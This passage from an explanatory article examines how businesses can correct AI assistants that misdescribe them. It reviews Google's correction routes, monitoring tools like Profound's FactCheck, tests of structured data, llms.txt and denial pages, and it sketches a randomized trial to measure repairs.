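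Google offers more ways to report or correct a wrong description because it keeps records about businesses as well as generating answers. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains that users can mark an Overview as bad, choose a category of problem and add details. Google receives the search and its results with the report, and says only that feedback helps it improve Overviews for everyone.

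A business can change its Google Business Profile more directly. Google usually reviews an edit within 10 minutes, though it sometimes takes 30 days and may refuse a change it can't confirm. According to Google's *About knowledge panels*, an official representative can also claim a knowledge panel, the box of facts that appears beside some search results, and suggest changes to it. Once the representative has proved their identity, Google can make some corrections directly, such as to links to social media profiles. These are the firmest commitments any of the companies makes, but they cover the profile and the panel, not the AI answer. An AI Overview could still combine a corrected profile with another firm's web page.

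### What a monitoring tool compares

Several firms, including LLM Listed with its Brand Protection service, sell software or services that repeat such checks automatically. Profound's FactCheck has the fullest public description. The customer marks questions that have definite answers, such as those about prices or features, and supplies a "knowledge base" of web pages and internal documents. Profound asks the assistants these questions, and its software picks out each checkable claim about the brand in their answers. According to Profound's *About FactCheck*, the tool then compares each claim with the knowledge base and labels it accurate, inaccurate or not relevant. For inaccurate claims, it lists the cited pages that seem to be responsible.

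An "inaccurate" label therefore means only that the answer disagrees with the customer's own documents, which may be out of date. The description also doesn't cover what happens when an answer is about another company. "Northgate sells pipes to the trade" may not contradict anything in a boiler firm's documents, so the software might label it "not relevant". A firm with a namesake should ask about this before buying.

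Profound says a large fitness wearable brand found that assistants misrepresented it 11% of the time in the first week. The brand corrected the source and "tracked the improvement", but Profound doesn't say how large the improvement was. AdExchanger notes that Profound can't guarantee an assistant will use a customer's new page instead of a competitor's incorrect one.

### Which common advice has a test behind it

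A checklist that Hung co-wrote for the law firm Reed Smith contains much of the usual advice. It recommends adding structured data (machine-readable labels), creating an llms.txt file, and using the same name, location and facts everywhere. It presents these as emerging best practices and cites no tests of them.

Structured data has had the most thorough test. *We Tracked 1,885 Pages Adding Schema. AI Citations Barely Moved* (Linehan, 2026) reports a study by Ahrefs, a search marketing software firm, that compared pages that added structured data with about 4,000 similar pages that didn't, over the 30 days before and after the change. Citations in Google's AI Mode rose 43% on the pages that added it, but they rose almost as much on the comparison pages. The difference was 2.4%, and for ChatGPT it was 2.2%, both small enough to be due to chance. Citations in AI Overviews fell by 4.6% relative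 to the comparison pages, for reasons that Ahrefs couldn't identify.

Each of these pages already had more than 100 AI Overview citations, so the result may not apply to a plumber whose site no assistant cites. Linehan also describes an experiment by searchVIU in which five AI products ignored structured data when they fetched a page directly.

Seer Interactive's *Do AI Models Reward Structured Data?* reports a more favourable result. On a client's travel site, visits from OpenAI's bots rose 12% on pages with expanded labels and fell 3% on comparison pages. But a bot can visit a page without ChatGPT citing it, let alone describing the company correctly. Neither test measured accuracy, so neither shows whether structured data can correct a false description.

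The case for llms.txt, a text file meant to guide AI systems around a website, is even weaker. Google doesn't use these files in its search engine. Search Engine Journal points out that other companies' AI agents might use them, but that isn't evidence that the file helps.

Consistent directory entries make more sense, since they remove conflicts that an assistant would otherwise have to resolve. They also help customers who never use AI. However, three assistants in WebMax Canada's audit identified all 16 businesses even though seven had conflicting details online. Consistent entries also can't distinguish two firms with the same name unless they include the company number.

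Another common suggestion is to publish an official page that denies false claims. Makosiewicz (2025) tested this for Ahrefs in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, using an invented paperweight maker called Xarumei. In the first round, eight AI products answered 56 questions, many with false premises. Perplexity failed about 40% of them, confusing Xarumei with the electronics company Xiaomi and describing it as a smartphone maker. Even a company with a unique name can be mistaken for a famous one if their names are similar.

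Makosiewicz then published an official question-and-answer page and planted three false stories about the firm elsewhere. The two versions of ChatGPT cited the official page in 84% of answers and repeated the false stories in under 7%. Gemini and Perplexity repeated the stories in 37% to 39% of answers, and Claude never used the website. Because the official page and the false stories went up together, the test can't show how much the page helped.

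Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* argues that the experiment actually tested which kinds of content AI products favour. This criticism is fair. For example, the company declined to give production figures on its official page, while the planted stories gave exact ones. A correction may therefore need to state the right fact as well as deny the wrong one. The models tested are also a year old, and newer ones may judge sources better.

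### What a fair trial would look like

Since February, Full Fact has asked major chatbots about claims just before it publishes its fact checks, partly to see how the checks affect later answers. These earlier measurements are a good start, but a fair trial would also include a comparison group chosen at random.

The comparison matters because companies usually look for help after seeing a wrong answer. If an assistant only occasionally confuses Northgate with another firm and Anna Cole happens to see one of those answers, the next answer she checks will probably be right even if she does nothing. An agency she hired between the two checks could sincerely claim to have fixed the error.

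Researchers could recruit companies that assistants repeatedly confuse with another business, and pair them by size, trade and amount of online coverage. Every company should get the same single change, such as a sentence on its website and Google profile giving its town, trade and company number. A coin toss would decide which company in each pair gets the change now and which gets it six months later. Two companies with the same name shouldn't both take part, because a clearer page about one could change the assistants' answers about the other.

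The researchers would put the same questions to each assistant seven times, by name alone and then with place and trade. They would do this before the repair, then a week, a month, three months and six months after it. The later rounds would show whether the effect fades, as Seer's did. Graders would compare the answers with a reference record without knowing which companies had received the repair. The effect is then:

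(repaired after − repaired before) − (waiting after − waiting before)

If confused answers fell from 60% to 30% among the repaired companies and from 60% to 45% among those still waiting, the repair would have reduced confusion by 15 percentage points, half the drop a simple before-and-after comparison would show.

The trial would have to be fairly large. If 30% of companies stop being confused without any help and 50% do after the repair, researchers would need roughly 90 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. With four assistants, each round would produce about 10,000 answers. If assistants confuse 5% of companies, researchers would need to screen about 3,600 to find 180 for the trial, although they could screen far fewer by starting with companies that have near-identical names on the company register.
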